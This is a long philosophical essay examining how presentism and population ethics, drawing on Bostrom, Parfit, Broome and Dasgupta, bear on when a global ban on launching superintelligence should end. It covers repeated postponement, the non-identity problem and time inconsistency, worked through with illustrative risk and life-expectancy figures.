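The planned launch dates settle near year 42, when the risk is about 52%. By then the risk has reached the threshold for the people alive at the time, so they have no reason to wait longer. They would also launch in year 42 if they reconsidered every year instead of only on the planned launch date.

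By year 42, more than half of the people alive in year 0 have died. Judged from year 0, a launch in year 42 gives the year-0 population 346 expected years, compared with 385 for a launch on the original date. They lose about a tenth of their expected lives to repeated postponements, though each was correct for the people who made it.

### "Its own reasons for delay"

Bostrom describes something similar in a footnote. One way an AI pause could go wrong, he writes, is that people keep extending a temporary pause without ever deciding to make it permanent. One possible cause is ordinary procrastination, as when someone resolves to swim but balks at the cold water. People often give far more weight to immediate drawbacks than to later ones, so they postpone the launch when the date arrives, then postpone it again on the next date.

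The other cause in the footnote can operate even when everyone is rational. If the people with influence over the launch are never very old or very sick, they would do best to wait for decades. By then, "a new cohort may have taken their place with its own reasons for delay".

He gives no numbers, but our example can show how this might work. Suppose only people aged 20 to 60 decide, and they consider only their own prospects. None of them will die within 20 years, so they choose to launch in 20 years. Twenty years later, a different group is aged 20 to 60, and they also choose to launch in 20 years. The launch never happens, however safe it becomes, and everyone dies at 80.

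This extreme result depends on the deciders being certain to survive the next 20 years. If 1 in 500 of them died each year, they would eventually launch, but only after about 200 years, when the risk had fallen to 11%. Bostrom finds that even people who no longer died could do best to launch without an extremely long delay if life afterwards would be much better, they valued later benefits somewhat less than earlier ones, and safety kept improving.

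Presentism also counts children and the old, so a committee of people aged 20 to 60 who ignore everyone else isn't applying it. In the main example, counting the old eventually ends the delay. But full presentism can also postpone a launch forever if the risk is very high and never falls. At a constant risk of 97%, the best launch date for the people alive in year 0 is year 38. By then the survivors have an average of 21 years left, while a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives them an expected 42 years. But the population in year 38 is as young as the first one was, so its best date is year 76. The ban becomes permanent even though no population thought a permanent ban was best.

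Bostrom thinks competition between AI developers would probably prevent endless postponement. He worries more about a single dominant actor, or an international body with broad discretion over timing. A global ban is meant to stop competitors from launching on their own, so if it works, it also removes the pressure that would otherwise end the delay.

### How fast the real population is replaced

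Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2026) tabulates the United Nations' projections of births and deaths for every year to 2100. In 2026 there are about 133 million births and 64 million deaths. Projected births from 2027 to 2050 total 3.2 billion, and the projected population in 2050 is about 9.7 billion. So if a ban began at the end of 2026, about a third of the people alive in 2050 would have been born under it, and about 6.5 billion of today's 8.3 billion people would still be alive.

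By 2100, people alive today would make up less than a quarter of the world's population. People aged 65 and over will then make up 24% of it, according to Pew Research Center's *5 facts about how the world’s population is expected to change by 2100*, and anyone alive today would be at least 73.

This is close to the rate of replacement in our example, where 30% of the population is new after 24 years. The example also assumes that everyone dies at the same age, which is false but becoming less so. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects that by the late 2050s, more than half of all deaths will happen at age 80 or older, compared with 17% in 1995.

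Unlike the population in the example, the real population is getting older. Pew Research Center gives a median age of 31 today and 42 in 2100. According to Statistics Times, the yearly death rate rises too, from 7.7 per thousand people in 2026 to 9.5 in 2050 and 12.1 in 2100, whereas in the example it is always 12.5. If we put these death rates into the formula and keep the other assumptions, the threshold for launching at once is 39% in 2026, 45% in 2050 and 51% in 2100. Later populations would therefore accept somewhat more risk than today's population as a whole.

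The people alive at a later date would still accept much less risk than the survivors of today's population. In 2057, for instance, about 16 in every thousand of those survivors would die, compared with 10 in every thousand people overall. By our rough calculation, if the risk is 80% in 2026 and falls by 1% a year, the best launch date for today's population is about 2057, at a risk of 59%. Repeatedly revising the date as the population changes would move the launch to about 2075, at a risk of 49%. That delay of about 18 years is almost the same as in the simple example. We had to guess how many people born during the ban would die young, but any plausible guess gives a similar answer.

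Birth rates are harder to predict. The United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, but the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a colleague expect a peak of only 9 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻 (*新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年*, 2026). With fewer births, newcomers would make up a smaller share of the population, and the postponements would be shorter.

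The newcomers may also be less patient than those in the example, who all live comfortably to 80. Pew Research Center projects that more than 60% of population growth by 2100 will come from the Democratic Republic of Congo, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Pakistan and Tanzania. Many people there are poor, and Bostrom argues that poor people should want an earlier launch. Poor countries have younger populations, but he finds that this doesn't make up for their shorter life expectancy. If those five countries are still much poorer than the rest of the world in 2050, counting the people born in them would delay the launch by less than we estimated.

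### After everyone from year 0 has died

So far the conflict has been between people whose lives overlap. A permanent ban outlasts all of them. In the example, the last of the people alive in year 0 die in year 80. Compare three plans that all keep the ban until then:

- Governments launch in year 90.
- They launch in year 200.
- They never launch.

Each person alive in year 0 lives the same life under all three plans, and they live 40 more years on average. The presentist sum *V*<sub>0</sub> is therefore the same for all three, so a presentist in year 0 is indifferent between them.

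Suppose governments announce a permanent ban in year 0 and their successors repeal it in year 90. The repeal contradicts no earlier presentist preference, because in year 0 the presentist didn't rank a permanent ban above one that would end in year 90. Time inconsistency, as defined earlier, requires the original plan to have been ranked above all the alternatives, and the permanent ban was at best tied with them.

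Two presentist verdicts can conflict only if someone who counted at the earlier date is still alive at the later one and has something to gain or lose. A repeal in year 40 can go against the year-0 verdict because half of the original population is still alive. By year 75 only 6% of them remain, and by year 80 conflict is no longer possible. In reality this would take longer, since some of today's children will live past 100, but few of them would be left in the last few decades.

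For the same reason, presentism can give only limited support to a permanent ban. A presentist in year 0 may prefer a ban that lasts as long as the people then alive, but has no reason to extend it to people born later. Drafters who want the treaty to bind people in year 90 have to appeal to something else, such as the welfare of future generations.

Most people care what happens after they die. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) finds that, in an economic model of people who care only about themselves, the risks of individual death and human extinction have the same effect on how impatient people are. If people also care about their descendants, the effects differ. Having children offers some protection against one's own death, because part of what one cares about survives, but none against extinction.

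Someone with such concerns in year 0 would care about a dangerous launch in year 90. If welfare depends partly on whether people's wishes are fulfilled, even after they die, those concerns belong in the year-0 sum, and a later repeal could conflict with them. If welfare consists only of experiences, the concerns matter only through the comfort or worry they cause while the person is alive.

It isn't clear how much weight these wishes would have. One reader of Bostrom's forum post argued that most people care mainly about those who already exist, citing falling birth rates. But people have few children for many reasons, including money and housing, so falling birth rates are weak evidence of how much they would mind if humanity died out.

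### Telling new people from new facts

The 1% yearly fall in risk is a guess because, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger. New evidence about the rate could move the launch date even if nobody were born during the ban.

Suppose an unexpected discovery in year 20 cuts the risk from 65% to 33%. The risk is then below the threshold for both the survivors from year 0 (about 60%) and the refreshed population (52%), so both groups should favor launching at once, five years early.

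Bad news can also bring the date forward. If researchers learned in year 20 that they could make no further progress, the risk would stay at 65%. Waiting would then achieve almost nothing, so both groups should again launch immediately. Neither change of date would be time-inconsistent.

When a real ban is extended or cut short, this suggests a way to separate the effect of new information from the effect of counting people born since year 0. An analyst can use the new information to work out the best date for the survivors from year 0 alone. The information accounts for any difference between that date and the original one, and counting the people born since accounts for any remaining gap between that date and the best date for everyone alive.

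Medical progress needs the same treatment because it also changes the death rate. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, because most people alive now could still expect to be alive then. Such news would lengthen the ban even if no more people were born. By contrast, the United Nations already expects life expectancy at birth to rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054, so a careful plan in year 0 would take that into account.

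If fewer children are born than expected, the refreshed population is older and its best launch date is earlier. Although this is new information, a presentist in year 0 would have had little reason to plan for it, because the number of births makes no direct difference to the people who counted then. The date moves only because the later presentist counts different people.

### When the date doesn't move

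A change of population moves the launch date only if the old and new groups have different thresholds and the risk falls between them. In the example, before year 25, both the survivors from year 0 and the refreshed population want to wait. After year 42, both would want to launch, so they disagree only during the 17 years between.

If the death rate were constant, the two groups would have the same threshold and would not disagree. Nobody's death rate is constant, but dangers that threaten people of every age equally would have a similar effect. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* distinguishes the danger of training stronger AI models, which a pause removes, from the danger of existing models, which continues. Suppose that existing AI and other threats had a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of the ban. Everyone would have more reason to hurry, and being young would offer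 less protection. By our arithmetic, the best date for the first population would be year 14, and repeated revision would move it only to year 18.

If the launch risk never falls and is below about 94%, the first population in the example should launch immediately, so no later generation gets to reconsider. If it stays above that level, the launch date keeps moving later, as in the 97% case.

The date also doesn't change when the risk is far from the threshold. If a launch in year 0 were only 40% likely to kill everyone, the people alive then would launch at once. If the risk were 75% and falling slowly, the old and the young might want different dates, but both would vote to keep the ban that year.

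The speed of safety research matters most. If the risk started at 80% and fell by 10% a year instead of 1%, the first population would plan to launch after about 17.5 years. Later populations would delay the launch by only about two years, to year 19.7, because the risk would pass quickly through the range where they and the first population disagree. Postponements are longer when safety research is slow, which is also when a presentist has the strongest reason to want a ban lasting decades.

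## Whether people born under the ban can say it was a mistake

In our example, the people alive around year 42 would do best to lift the ban. If they don't, and it is still in force in year 70, the people alive then can repeal it. They can also say that their predecessors should never have adopted it, but that judgment needs different reasons. A presentist has much better reasons for repealing the ban than for condemning its adoption.

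People in year 70 decide whether to repeal the ban by comparing launching a superintelligence now, launching it later and never launching it. Everyone they count exists in all three cases, and how the ban began makes no difference. To say that adopting the ban was a mistake, they have to compare what happened with what would have happened if governments had acted differently in year 0. Most of them would never have been born in that case.

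### Noor's two complaints

Noor is born in year 40 and has a good life. In year 70 she is 30, and the risk of a launch has fallen from 80% to 40%. Like everyone in the example, she will die on her 80th birthday unless a launch succeeds first.

If the ban is never lifted, she has 50 years left. A launch in year 70 would give her an expected 846 years, and one just before she turned 80 would give her about 1,115, because the risk keeps falling and she is sure to survive the wait. So she has no personal complaint against a few more decades of delay, but she has a very large one against anyone who intends to keep the ban forever.

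Her complaint about the ban's adoption is harder to make out. Suppose that governments had launched superintelligence in year 0 instead:

1. Like Ada in the earlier example, Noor never exists. A failed launch kills her grandparents, and after a successful one they have different children, or none.
2. Under the ban, Noor exists and her life is good.
3. A good life is not worse for her than never existing, so adopting the ban was not worse for her than launching.

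Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, called the difficulty behind this argument the non-identity problem. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm. Parfit argued that if your parents had conceived a child a month earlier or later, they would have had somebody else. He thought this was true on every plausible theory of what makes you the person you are. Even if you could in principle have grown from different cells, the child your parents had instead would have been no more like you than a brother or sister.

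Large policies change whom people marry and when they conceive. Parfit noted in an earlier essay, *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, that even a fuel crisis is enough to change the timing of many conceptions. The share of people who owe their existence to a policy then grows over time. Parfit supposed that, for an ordinary economic policy, it would include everyone within about three centuries. For the choice between a ban and an immediate launch, it would include everyone much sooner.

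Parfit left open whether bringing people into existence can benefit them. If it can, the ban benefited Noor, and if it can't, the ban was neither better nor worse for her than a launch. She could say that adopting the ban was worse for her only if her life were not worth living.

Whether Noor can complain about a decision depends on whether it came before or after her conception. A launch in year 42, when she was two, would have given her about 670 expected years of life, compared with 78 under a permanent ban, so she can complain that nobody lifted the ban then. But she probably can't complain about the treaty's wording in year 0, because even a different end date would have changed people's plans, and therefore who was born.

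There could be exceptions. Suppose that a month before Noor's conception, officials secretly destroyed the equipment needed to restart research, and nobody's daily life changed. Noor would have been born anyway, so the officials left her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Parfit has a similar case, in which someone leaves broken glass in a wood and it cuts a child a hundred years later. It doesn't matter that the child did not exist yet if the same child would otherwise have walked there unharmed.

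### People who were alive in year 0

Other people can say the ban itself was worse for them. Noor's great-grandmother Elena was 60 in year 0 and died in year 20. Idris, a neighbour, was five in year 0 and is now 75. The table gives the years of life each could expect under different plans, counted from year 0 for Elena and Idris and from birth for Noor. We calculated the figures ourselves from the example.

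| Person | Launch in year 0 | Ban lifted in year 25 | Ban lifted in year 70 | Ban never lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elena | 280 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Idris | 280 | 554 | 916 | 75 |
| Noor | Never exists | Never exists | 876 | 80 |

Elena lost 260 expected years because of the ban. Lifting it in year 25, the best date for the population of year 0 as a whole, would not have helped her, because she was already dead. Idris stood to gain a great deal from waiting, so he objects only to how long the ban has lasted, since he now has only five years left.

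These are complaints about people's prospects, and nobody will ever know how a launch in year 0 would have turned out. It would probably have killed Idris when he was five. A supporter of the ban might tell him that he has had 70 years he would otherwise have lost, so he has nothing to complain about.

One of Parfit's examples gives us a reason to doubt this reply. A careless driver hits you, and you lose a leg. A year later a war breaks out, and the injury keeps you from being conscripted and killed. The driver is still to blame, because blame depends on the effects people could have predicted. Likewise, we should judge the people who adopted the ban by the odds they gave Elena and Idris.

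### Whether a presentist can count the dead

By year 70, Elena has been dead for fifty years. Presentists count the people who exist at the time of a choice, but the definition leaves open whom to count when we look back on a choice somebody else made long ago.

They could count whoever is alive when they make the judgement. Elena then drops out when she dies, and Idris in year 75. After year 80, everyone who could have lost anything from the ban's adoption is dead, so it can't have been worse for anyone who counts. It is hard to believe that the ban could become blameless just because its victims have died. This way of counting also conflicts with what Parfit says about a 14-year-old girl who is deciding whether to have a child. He argues that if it is true in 1990 that it would be better for her to wait, then in 2020 it must be true that it would have been better if she had waited.

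The other possibility is to count the people who were alive in year 0, when governments made the choice. This seems the better reading, since that choice is the one being judged. Elena then counts in full, because the sum for year 0, *V*<sub>0</sub>, already included her. In the example, these people would do best on average if the ban ended in year 25, and a permanent ban would be much worse for them than an immediate launch. So a presentist in year 70 can say that it was right to adopt a ban but wrong to adopt one that nobody would lift. Later births and deaths don't change that verdict.

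Noor can therefore condemn a permanent ban for what it did to Elena, even though adopting it was not worse for Noor herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* makes a similar point about slavery and the Holocaust. People born afterwards may owe their existence to these events, which makes it harder for them to claim compensation on their own behalf, but the people who suffered at the time were still wronged.

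### Launching early, or making the ban irreversible

In his earlier essay, Parfit compared two social policies. Under the Short Term Policy, life is slightly better for about three generations, worse for the fourth, and much worse for several more. Under the Long Term Policy, the later generations do much better but consist of different people. So nobody is ever worse off under the Short Term Policy than they would otherwise have been, and the people alive at the start are better off. A principle that counts only effects on particular people therefore favors the Short Term Policy. Parfit was most disturbed that this principle gives no weight to the collapse that follows.

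*Reasons and Persons* has a similar case called Depletion, in which a community uses up its resources. In *Persons in Prospect*, David Velleman imagines people born after such a policy reading by candlelight in the twenty-second century. He writes that they must admit we couldn't have saved resources for them, because if we had, they would never have existed.

A ban that ends with a safer launch is more like the Long Term Policy, since it burdens people like Elena and gives much of the benefit to later people. A generation could do the opposite by launching early. However reckless that was, nobody born afterwards could say it was worse for them, because they would owe their existence to the launch if it succeeded, and there would be no later people if it failed.

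But everyone the launch might kill is alive when it happens, so a presentist counts them all. The launch differs in this way from the Risky Policy, another of Parfit's cases, in which a community buries nuclear waste and an earthquake releases the radiation many centuries later, killing thousands of people at about the age of 40. None of them would have existed under a safer policy, so their deaths don't count against the risky one if a policy is wrong only when it makes particular people worse off.

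An irreversible ban is closer to Depletion. The people of year 0 wouldn't want one that took effect at once, because it would rule out a launch in year 25. But suppose they arrange for the last chip factories and research records to be destroyed in year 80, when they will all be dead and so lose nothing by it. From then on, people live for 80 years each. A launch in year 90 would have carried a 32% risk, but if it had succeeded, people would have lived much longer. Most of those longer lives would have been lived by other people, so almost nobody born after year 80 can say that the arrangement was worse for them.

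A presentist in year 0 has no reason to object to this plan, and even a small benefit, such as cheaper enforcement, would be a reason to adopt it. Parfit warned about such policies in a note to the earlier essay, writing that what is best for existing people might prevent a far higher quality of life from ever being reached.

Suppose instead that people make the ban irreversible in year 60, when Noor is 20. She loses her chance of a much longer life, and a presentist counts that loss. Is this any worse than leaving someone born in year 90 with an equally short life?

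Parfit examined this kind of question with two medical programmes, only one of which a government can afford. One treats pregnant women for a condition that would disable the children they are carrying. The other advises women with a different condition to wait two months, until it has passed, before conceiving. With either programme, a thousand couples a year have a healthy child instead of a disabled one. Cancelling the first is worse for the children it would have cured, but cancelling the second is worse for no child, because under that programme the parents would have had different children.

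Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile, and said that more of the people he knew agreed than disagreed. Anyone who agrees should think the two ways of making the ban irreversible are equally bad, other things being equal. A presentist can't think this, which seems a stronger reason to doubt presentism than anything about Noor's own complaint.

### Complaints that don't depend on being worse off

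The simplest reply to the non-identity problem is that a choice can be bad without being bad for anyone. Parfit suggested that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. This principle explains what is wrong with Depletion when the numbers are equal, but it doesn't apply to a launch that might leave nobody alive. Parfit looked for a wider principle, which he called Theory X, but had not found it by the end of the book.

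The total view does cover such cases, but it implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. It may also disappoint Noor. If the future could contain a great many good lives, a launch with an 80% chance of ending humanity would have lost most of them in expectation. She could condemn an irreversible ban, but she might have to accept that adopting a ban in the first place was right.

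Another reply appeals to the odds in year 0. Noor's chance of ever existing was tiny under any treaty, and it may have been no higher under a treaty without an end date than under a renewable one. If she did exist under a renewable treaty, she would have a better chance of a long life. So on the odds in year 0, the treaty without an end date was worse for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this kind of argument works for only some non-identity cases. The argument doesn't show that Noor would have been better off with an immediate launch, which would probably have left no humans. It also doesn't help a presentist in year 0, who doesn't count Noor whatever her odds.

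Some philosophers appeal to rights instead. James Woodward imagines an airline agent who refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and kills everyone on board. The refusal saved Smith's life, but it still violated his rights. Perhaps the people of year 0 violated Noor's rights too, although she is no worse off.

Parfit doubted that rights could solve the whole problem. He described a man who wrote an angry letter to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother had been 14 when he was born, and he was glad to be alive despite his hard early years. Parfit thought that if anyone told the man his mother had violated his right to a good start in life, he could waive that right. Velleman argues instead that being glad to be born doesn't waive the right. Parfit admitted that not everyone would waive it, and Noor might not.

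It is also unclear which right Noor would be claiming. Parfit thought people who already live much better than their predecessors have no right to live better still. If ordinary medicine keeps improving under the ban, Noor probably lives at least as well as Elena did. A right not to be born under a permanent ban would imply that Noor's parents wronged her by having her, even if they had voted against the ban every time they could.

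A right not to be bound forever by people she could never vote against seems more plausible. But the people who wrote the treaty died before Noor was born, so she could never demand anything of them. Campos argues in *The Rights of Future Persons under Attack* that the duty to protect someone's actual interests seems to fall on people alive at the same time. If so, Noor's claim is against her contemporaries, who owe her a chance to end the ban.

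### Being glad to exist

Suppose Noor says the ban was a mistake but doesn't wish she had never been born. It may seem that she has to approve of the ban, since she wouldn't exist without it.

*Possible Persons and the Problems of Posterity* (Grey, 1996) rejects this inference. Grey's grandparents would never have met without the First World War. He is glad to exist, but he still thinks the war was a monumental act of folly. He argues that later people can be glad to exist and still say that their predecessors should have chosen differently, because the later people's existence "was not a relevant fact at the time".

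This seems right, and it answers the charge that Noor is being inconsistent. She still needs a reason to think the ban was a mistake. Grey relies on impersonal principles, which a presentist rejects. But Noor can also point to Elena, who existed in year 0 and lost a great deal. A presentist can accept that reason as long as the verdict also takes into account everyone else alive in year 0.

Supporters of the ban might argue in the other direction, saying in year 0 that we should do it because our descendants will be glad we did. Harman (2009) examines arguments of this form in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires*. One of her examples is the same choice facing a 14-year-old girl. If the girl has a child now, she will love that child and be glad she didn't wait. If she waits, she will love a different child and be glad she waited. Her future gladness would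 support either choice, so she can't use it to decide between them.

In year 70 of the ban, nearly everyone under 70 may be glad that governments adopted it, because they wouldn't exist otherwise. If governments had launched superintelligence in year 0 and the launch had succeeded, the people born afterwards would have been just as glad of that. If it had failed, everyone would have died, so nobody could regret it. A poll in year 70 could therefore show whether people want to keep the ban, but not whether governments were right to adopt it.

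## Whether changing verdicts show a fault in the view

In year 0 of our example, presentists plan a launch for year 25. In year 25, presentists with the same forecast want to wait. A critic could say that this discredits presentism, because a moral view shouldn't lead people to adopt a plan and then drop it when nothing unexpected has happened.

Part of the complaint is practical. People in year 0 can't fully commit later generations to a plan, and Mononen, in *Dynamically Consistent Intergenerational Welfare*, calls consistency over time crucial to a credible evaluation of such plans. Telling the people of year 0 that year 25 is the best launch date doesn't help them much if they can foresee that their successors will refuse to launch then.

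The changes can also do damage. In the earlier case where a launch is always 97% likely to kill everyone, each population postpones it. The first population would choose to launch in year 38. At every date up to then, the people alive would prefer a launch in year 38 to none, because even an immediate launch would give them slightly more expected years than they have without one. Each population follows presentism correctly, but together they bring about a result that all of them think is worse than a plan they could have kept to.

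The main example isn't as bad as this. For any proposed launch date before year 42, the people alive on that date would, as a group, rather wait until year 42. So there is no plan to launch earlier that every population would have preferred.

### Different people, different verdicts

A presentist can reply that nobody has contradicted themselves. A trade union, for example, might ask for better pensions when most of its members are close to retirement, and for higher starting pay thirty years later, when most are young. We wouldn't call the union incoherent, since its officials are supposed to represent the current members.

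But union officials don't claim that everyone ought to want what their members want. Presentism is supposed to be an account of which choice is right, so a presentist who gives this reply has to accept that the right choice depends on who is choosing. The economist Partha Dasgupta has developed the most detailed theory of this kind. The philosopher John Broome formalises and criticises it in *The Welfare Economics of Population* (Broome, 1996).

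On Dasgupta's theory there is no single ranking of outcomes from better to worse. Each population has its own. If *J* is a population and *w<sub>i</sub>(x)* is again person *i*'s welfare, the value of outcome *x* relative to *J* is

*v<sub>J</sub>(x)* = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>(x)* over members of *J* + *t* × Σ *w<sub>i</sub>(x)* over everyone else who lives in *x*.

Here *t* is a weight between 0 and 1, not a date. Members of the population *J* count in full and outsiders count at the weight *t*. If *t* is 1, the verdict is the same for every population, and we have the total view. If *t* is 0 and *J* is everyone now alive, we have presentism. Dasgupta isn't a presentist, because he thinks good lives are part of the good even when nobody has started living them yet.

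One might expect a population simply to choose whatever comes top of its own ranking. Dasgupta instead gives it a procedure with two stages:

1. Sort the options into classes, so that all the options in a class contain exactly the same people. Within each class, keep the option with the highest total welfare for those people, counting them all equally.
2. Compare the options that remain, using the ranking of the population that is making the choice.

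### The couple and the child

Broome tests this with the example of a couple deciding whether to have a child. Their own welfare is the same whatever they do. If they have the child, they can arrange for her welfare to be either 2 or 1. Most of us think it doesn't matter morally whether they have her, but that if they do, they should give her the better life.

The two options with the child contain the same people, so the couple compare them at stage one and keep the one where she gets 2. At stage two, they compare that option with staying childless. If *t* is 0, the two are tied, which is the answer most of us wanted. If *t* is even slightly above 0, the couple ought to have the child.

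Broome's harder example has parents who already have one child and may have another.

| Option | Each parent | First child | Second child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One child | 4 | 5 | – | 13 |
| Two children, treated unequally | 4 | 6 | 1 | 15 |
| Two children, treated equally | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

In stage one, equal treatment beats the other option with a second child by 16 to 15. In stage two, the existing family values equal treatment at 12 + 4*t* and having one child at 13, so they should stop at one child if *t* is less than a quarter.

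This result depends on an option the family rejects. If equal treatment were impossible, unequal treatment would pass stage one and then beat having one child, by 14 + *t* to 13. Choices like this violate a standard condition of rational choice, but Broome doesn't count this against the theory, because our intuitions about having children violate such conditions too.

### Choosing between a launch and two bans

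Suppose the people of year 0 can launch at once, impose a 25-year ban or impose a 42-year ban. Broome's version of the theory doesn't cover risk, so we use expected years of life, as before, and leave out anyone born after a launch. We also assume that the first 25 years go the same way under both bans, so the same children are born. The figures are our own.

| Expected years of life | Launch at once | 25-year ban | 42-year ban |
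|---|---|---|---|
| People alive in year 0, from then on | 280 | 385 | 346 |
| People born in years 0 to 25, from birth | Never exist | About 540 | About 700 |
| People born in years 25 to 42, from birth | Never exist | Never exist | About 675 |

If we follow the procedure literally, each option contains a different set of people, so stage one eliminates nothing. At stage two, with *t* at 0, the people of year 0 choose the 25-year ban. In year 25 their successors run the procedure again. Launching immediately would give them 529 expected years each and waiting until year 42 would give them 539, so they wait. The verdict changes just as it does under presentism, and from Dasgupta's theory we can conclude only that each population has correctly followed its own ranking.

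The result is different if we follow the example of the couple more closely. Their two options with a child share a population because the choice between them concerns how to treat someone who will exist either way. Children born in the first 25 years will likewise exist under either ban. So we leave out the people born after year 25, who exist only under the longer ban, and put both bans in one class.

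For every 80 people alive in year 0, another 25 are born by year 25. A longer ban takes about 3,100 expected years in total from the original 80 and gives the 25 newcomers about 3,900, so the 42-year ban is kept at stage one. At stage two, the people of year 0 adopt it because they prefer it to launching at once, by 346 years to 280. Their successors would agree if offered the same two dates in year 25.

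On this reading, the procedure removes the inconsistency, but it requires the people of year 0 to act against their own ranking. They each give up 39 expected years for people who don't count under that ranking.

### Broome's objections

Dasgupta justifies the lower weight by comparing a population to a community, such as a family, whose members have special claims on one another. He treats people who haven't been born as outsiders. Broome thinks this is a mistake, because outsiders such as foreigners have interests that we may be entitled to put second, whereas a child nobody has conceived has no interest in being created. Creating her wouldn't make her better off than she would otherwise have been.

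He presses the point further in his half of *The Value of a Person* (Broome and Morton, 1994). *t* has to be exactly 0 to match the intuition that having a child is morally neutral, but no community could plausibly be justified in giving outsiders no weight. A presentist who relies on the comparison with a community has the same problem, because the comparison supports caring less about people born in year 10 but not ignoring them.

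The procedure also treats people's identities as more important than they seem to be. In the example with two children, suppose the second child would be a different person under unequal treatment than under equal treatment, perhaps because the parents would conceive a month later. The two options still contain the same number of people, but they now fall into different classes. Unequal treatment therefore survives stage one and wins at stage two, whereas before the answer was to have one child. Broome doubts that this can be right. The obvious repair is to sort options by how many people they contain, but a number of people isn't a community, so the original justification no longer applies.

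This matters for the ban because we had to assume that the same children would be born under both treaties. In reality, different end dates would lead to different children, as Noor's case showed. The two bans would then have no newcomers in common, so the procedure again leads to a recommendation of 25 years and a later change of mind.

Broome's last objection seems to us the most damaging to the defence that different generations are different agents. Suppose the parents could decide before conceiving a second child whether to treat the children equally. With a low *t*, the existing family's own ranking puts unequal treatment above equal treatment. Broome thinks they clearly should choose equal treatment if they are going to have the child, and that Dasgupta would agree. But then the family's own ranking isn't a guide to what it should do, and Broome can't see what the ranking means.

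If the parents did follow their own ranking, they would work to bring about unequal treatment until conception and then work against it. Broome finds this implausible because the parents belong to both populations. Most people in our example also belong to both, since 69% of those alive in year 0 are still alive in year 25. A committed presentist who is 30 when the ban begins should campaign for a launch in year 25, and at 55 should campaign against it. We can't describe this as one agent disagreeing with another.

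Generations overlap, as John Quiggin (2012) points out in *“Future generations” are already here*, which argues against discounting future welfare. At a discount rate of 3% a year, with 25 years between generations, the lifetime welfare of people in their fifties counts twice as much as their children's and four times as much as their grandchildren's, even though all three generations may be alive together. Presentists avoid that result because they count everyone alive equally. But Quiggin also says that we can't coherently separate current generations from future ones at any point. Presentists can draw a line at any given moment, but it moves with every birth, so there is no single moment when the decision passes from one generation to the next.

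### What Dasgupta can say back

*Lives and well-being* (Dasgupta, 1988) argues that we shouldn't expect one overall ethical ordering when the size of future generations is itself a matter of choice. *Birth and Death* (Dasgupta, 2016) calls this theory Generation-Relative Utilitarianism and responds to critics who had called it incoherent. Dasgupta replies that the incoherence arises only if we evaluate the options "from nowhere", when the point of the theory is that it matters where we evaluate them from. INET Oxford's summary of his lecture on the same material, also titled *Birth and Death*, describes the apparent circles in the rankings as illusory, because the set of people who count changes between comparisons.

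This answers the charge of contradiction, but it doesn't explain why a change in who is alive should reverse what the 55-year-old campaigner ought to work for.

Dasgupta's account of parents comes closer to doing so. According to DesRoches's review of *Time and the Generations*, Dasgupta's 2019 book, potential parents give less weight to children they might have than to themselves and the children they already have. But they know in advance that they will want to share equally with any child they do have, so they can take their later feelings into account when they decide. The people of year 0 could do the same by choosing a date that they expect to keep endorsing.

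In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, Mogensen looks for a better foundation for the weights. He explores the idea that we may favour nearer generations as we favour closer relatives, and defends it against objections from Parfit. If the idea works, it supports giving people in year 10 somewhat less weight than ourselves, whereas presentism gives no weight to people who don't yet exist.

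It's also unclear why partiality should stop at the people now alive. In *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta's Birth and Death*, Maskin agrees with Dasgupta that the people now alive are the right frame of reference. He also considers, but doesn't recommend, a version where each person gives less weight to everyone else, including their own contemporaries. Still, a presentist who appeals to partiality needs to explain why strangers on the other side of the world count in full while next year's babies don't count at all.

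### The curriculum

Presentism also gives odd results in cases that don't involve superintelligence. *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter* (tlevin, 2022) describes an education official who spends a year writing a better kindergarten curriculum. Schools are slow to adopt it, so it is first taught six years later, when most of the pupils are five years old. None of them existed when the official did the work. A presentist would have to say that their happier schooling gave the official no reason to write it, but that a second-grade curriculum would have been worthwhile because its pupils were already babies.

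We can turn this into a small case of time inconsistency. Suppose the official sets aside money to spend on one of the two grades in six years, and that the money would do twice as much good in kindergarten. A presentist promises it to the second grade, because the future kindergarten pupils don't exist yet. Six years later they do exist, so a presentist who still has the money gives it to them instead, even though nobody has learned anything new in the meantime.

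Michael Plant, a philosopher who commented on the post, called its cases uncharitable because they don't address the strongest person-affecting views. tlevin replied that other versions do escape these cases, and that the aim was to answer an objection people actually make. Another commenter suggested that it's enough to believe that some population will exist and will benefit. Future people would then count if they will exist whatever we do, and only those whose existence depends on our choices would not. That may be a good answer, but it gives up presentism.

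A presentist might say instead that the curriculum benefits people already alive, because would-be parents want good schools. But then the children's education would matter only because their parents want it, which seems to miss the main reason for improving it.

Floris (2026) proposes a compromise in which people who are likely enough to exist have moral status now, as "expected persons", but matter less than people who already exist. On this view, the official has a good reason to write the kindergarten curriculum. The verdict on the ban would also change less over time. People expected to be born later would count for something in year 0 and for more once they were born, so the people of year 0 would choose a date later than year 25, and their successors would have less reason to change it.

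### If our ancestors had been presentists

One commenter on Bostrom's paper objected that earlier generations of presentists would have gambled humanity away. To illustrate with our own numbers, suppose every generation can try a project that has a 20% chance of killing everyone, a 1% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years to live, and otherwise no effect. People with 40 years left lose 8 expected years from the risk of death and gain 13.6 from the chance of living 1,400 years instead of 40, so a presentist recommends trying it. If every generation does so, humanity is twenty times as likely to end in extinction as in long life.

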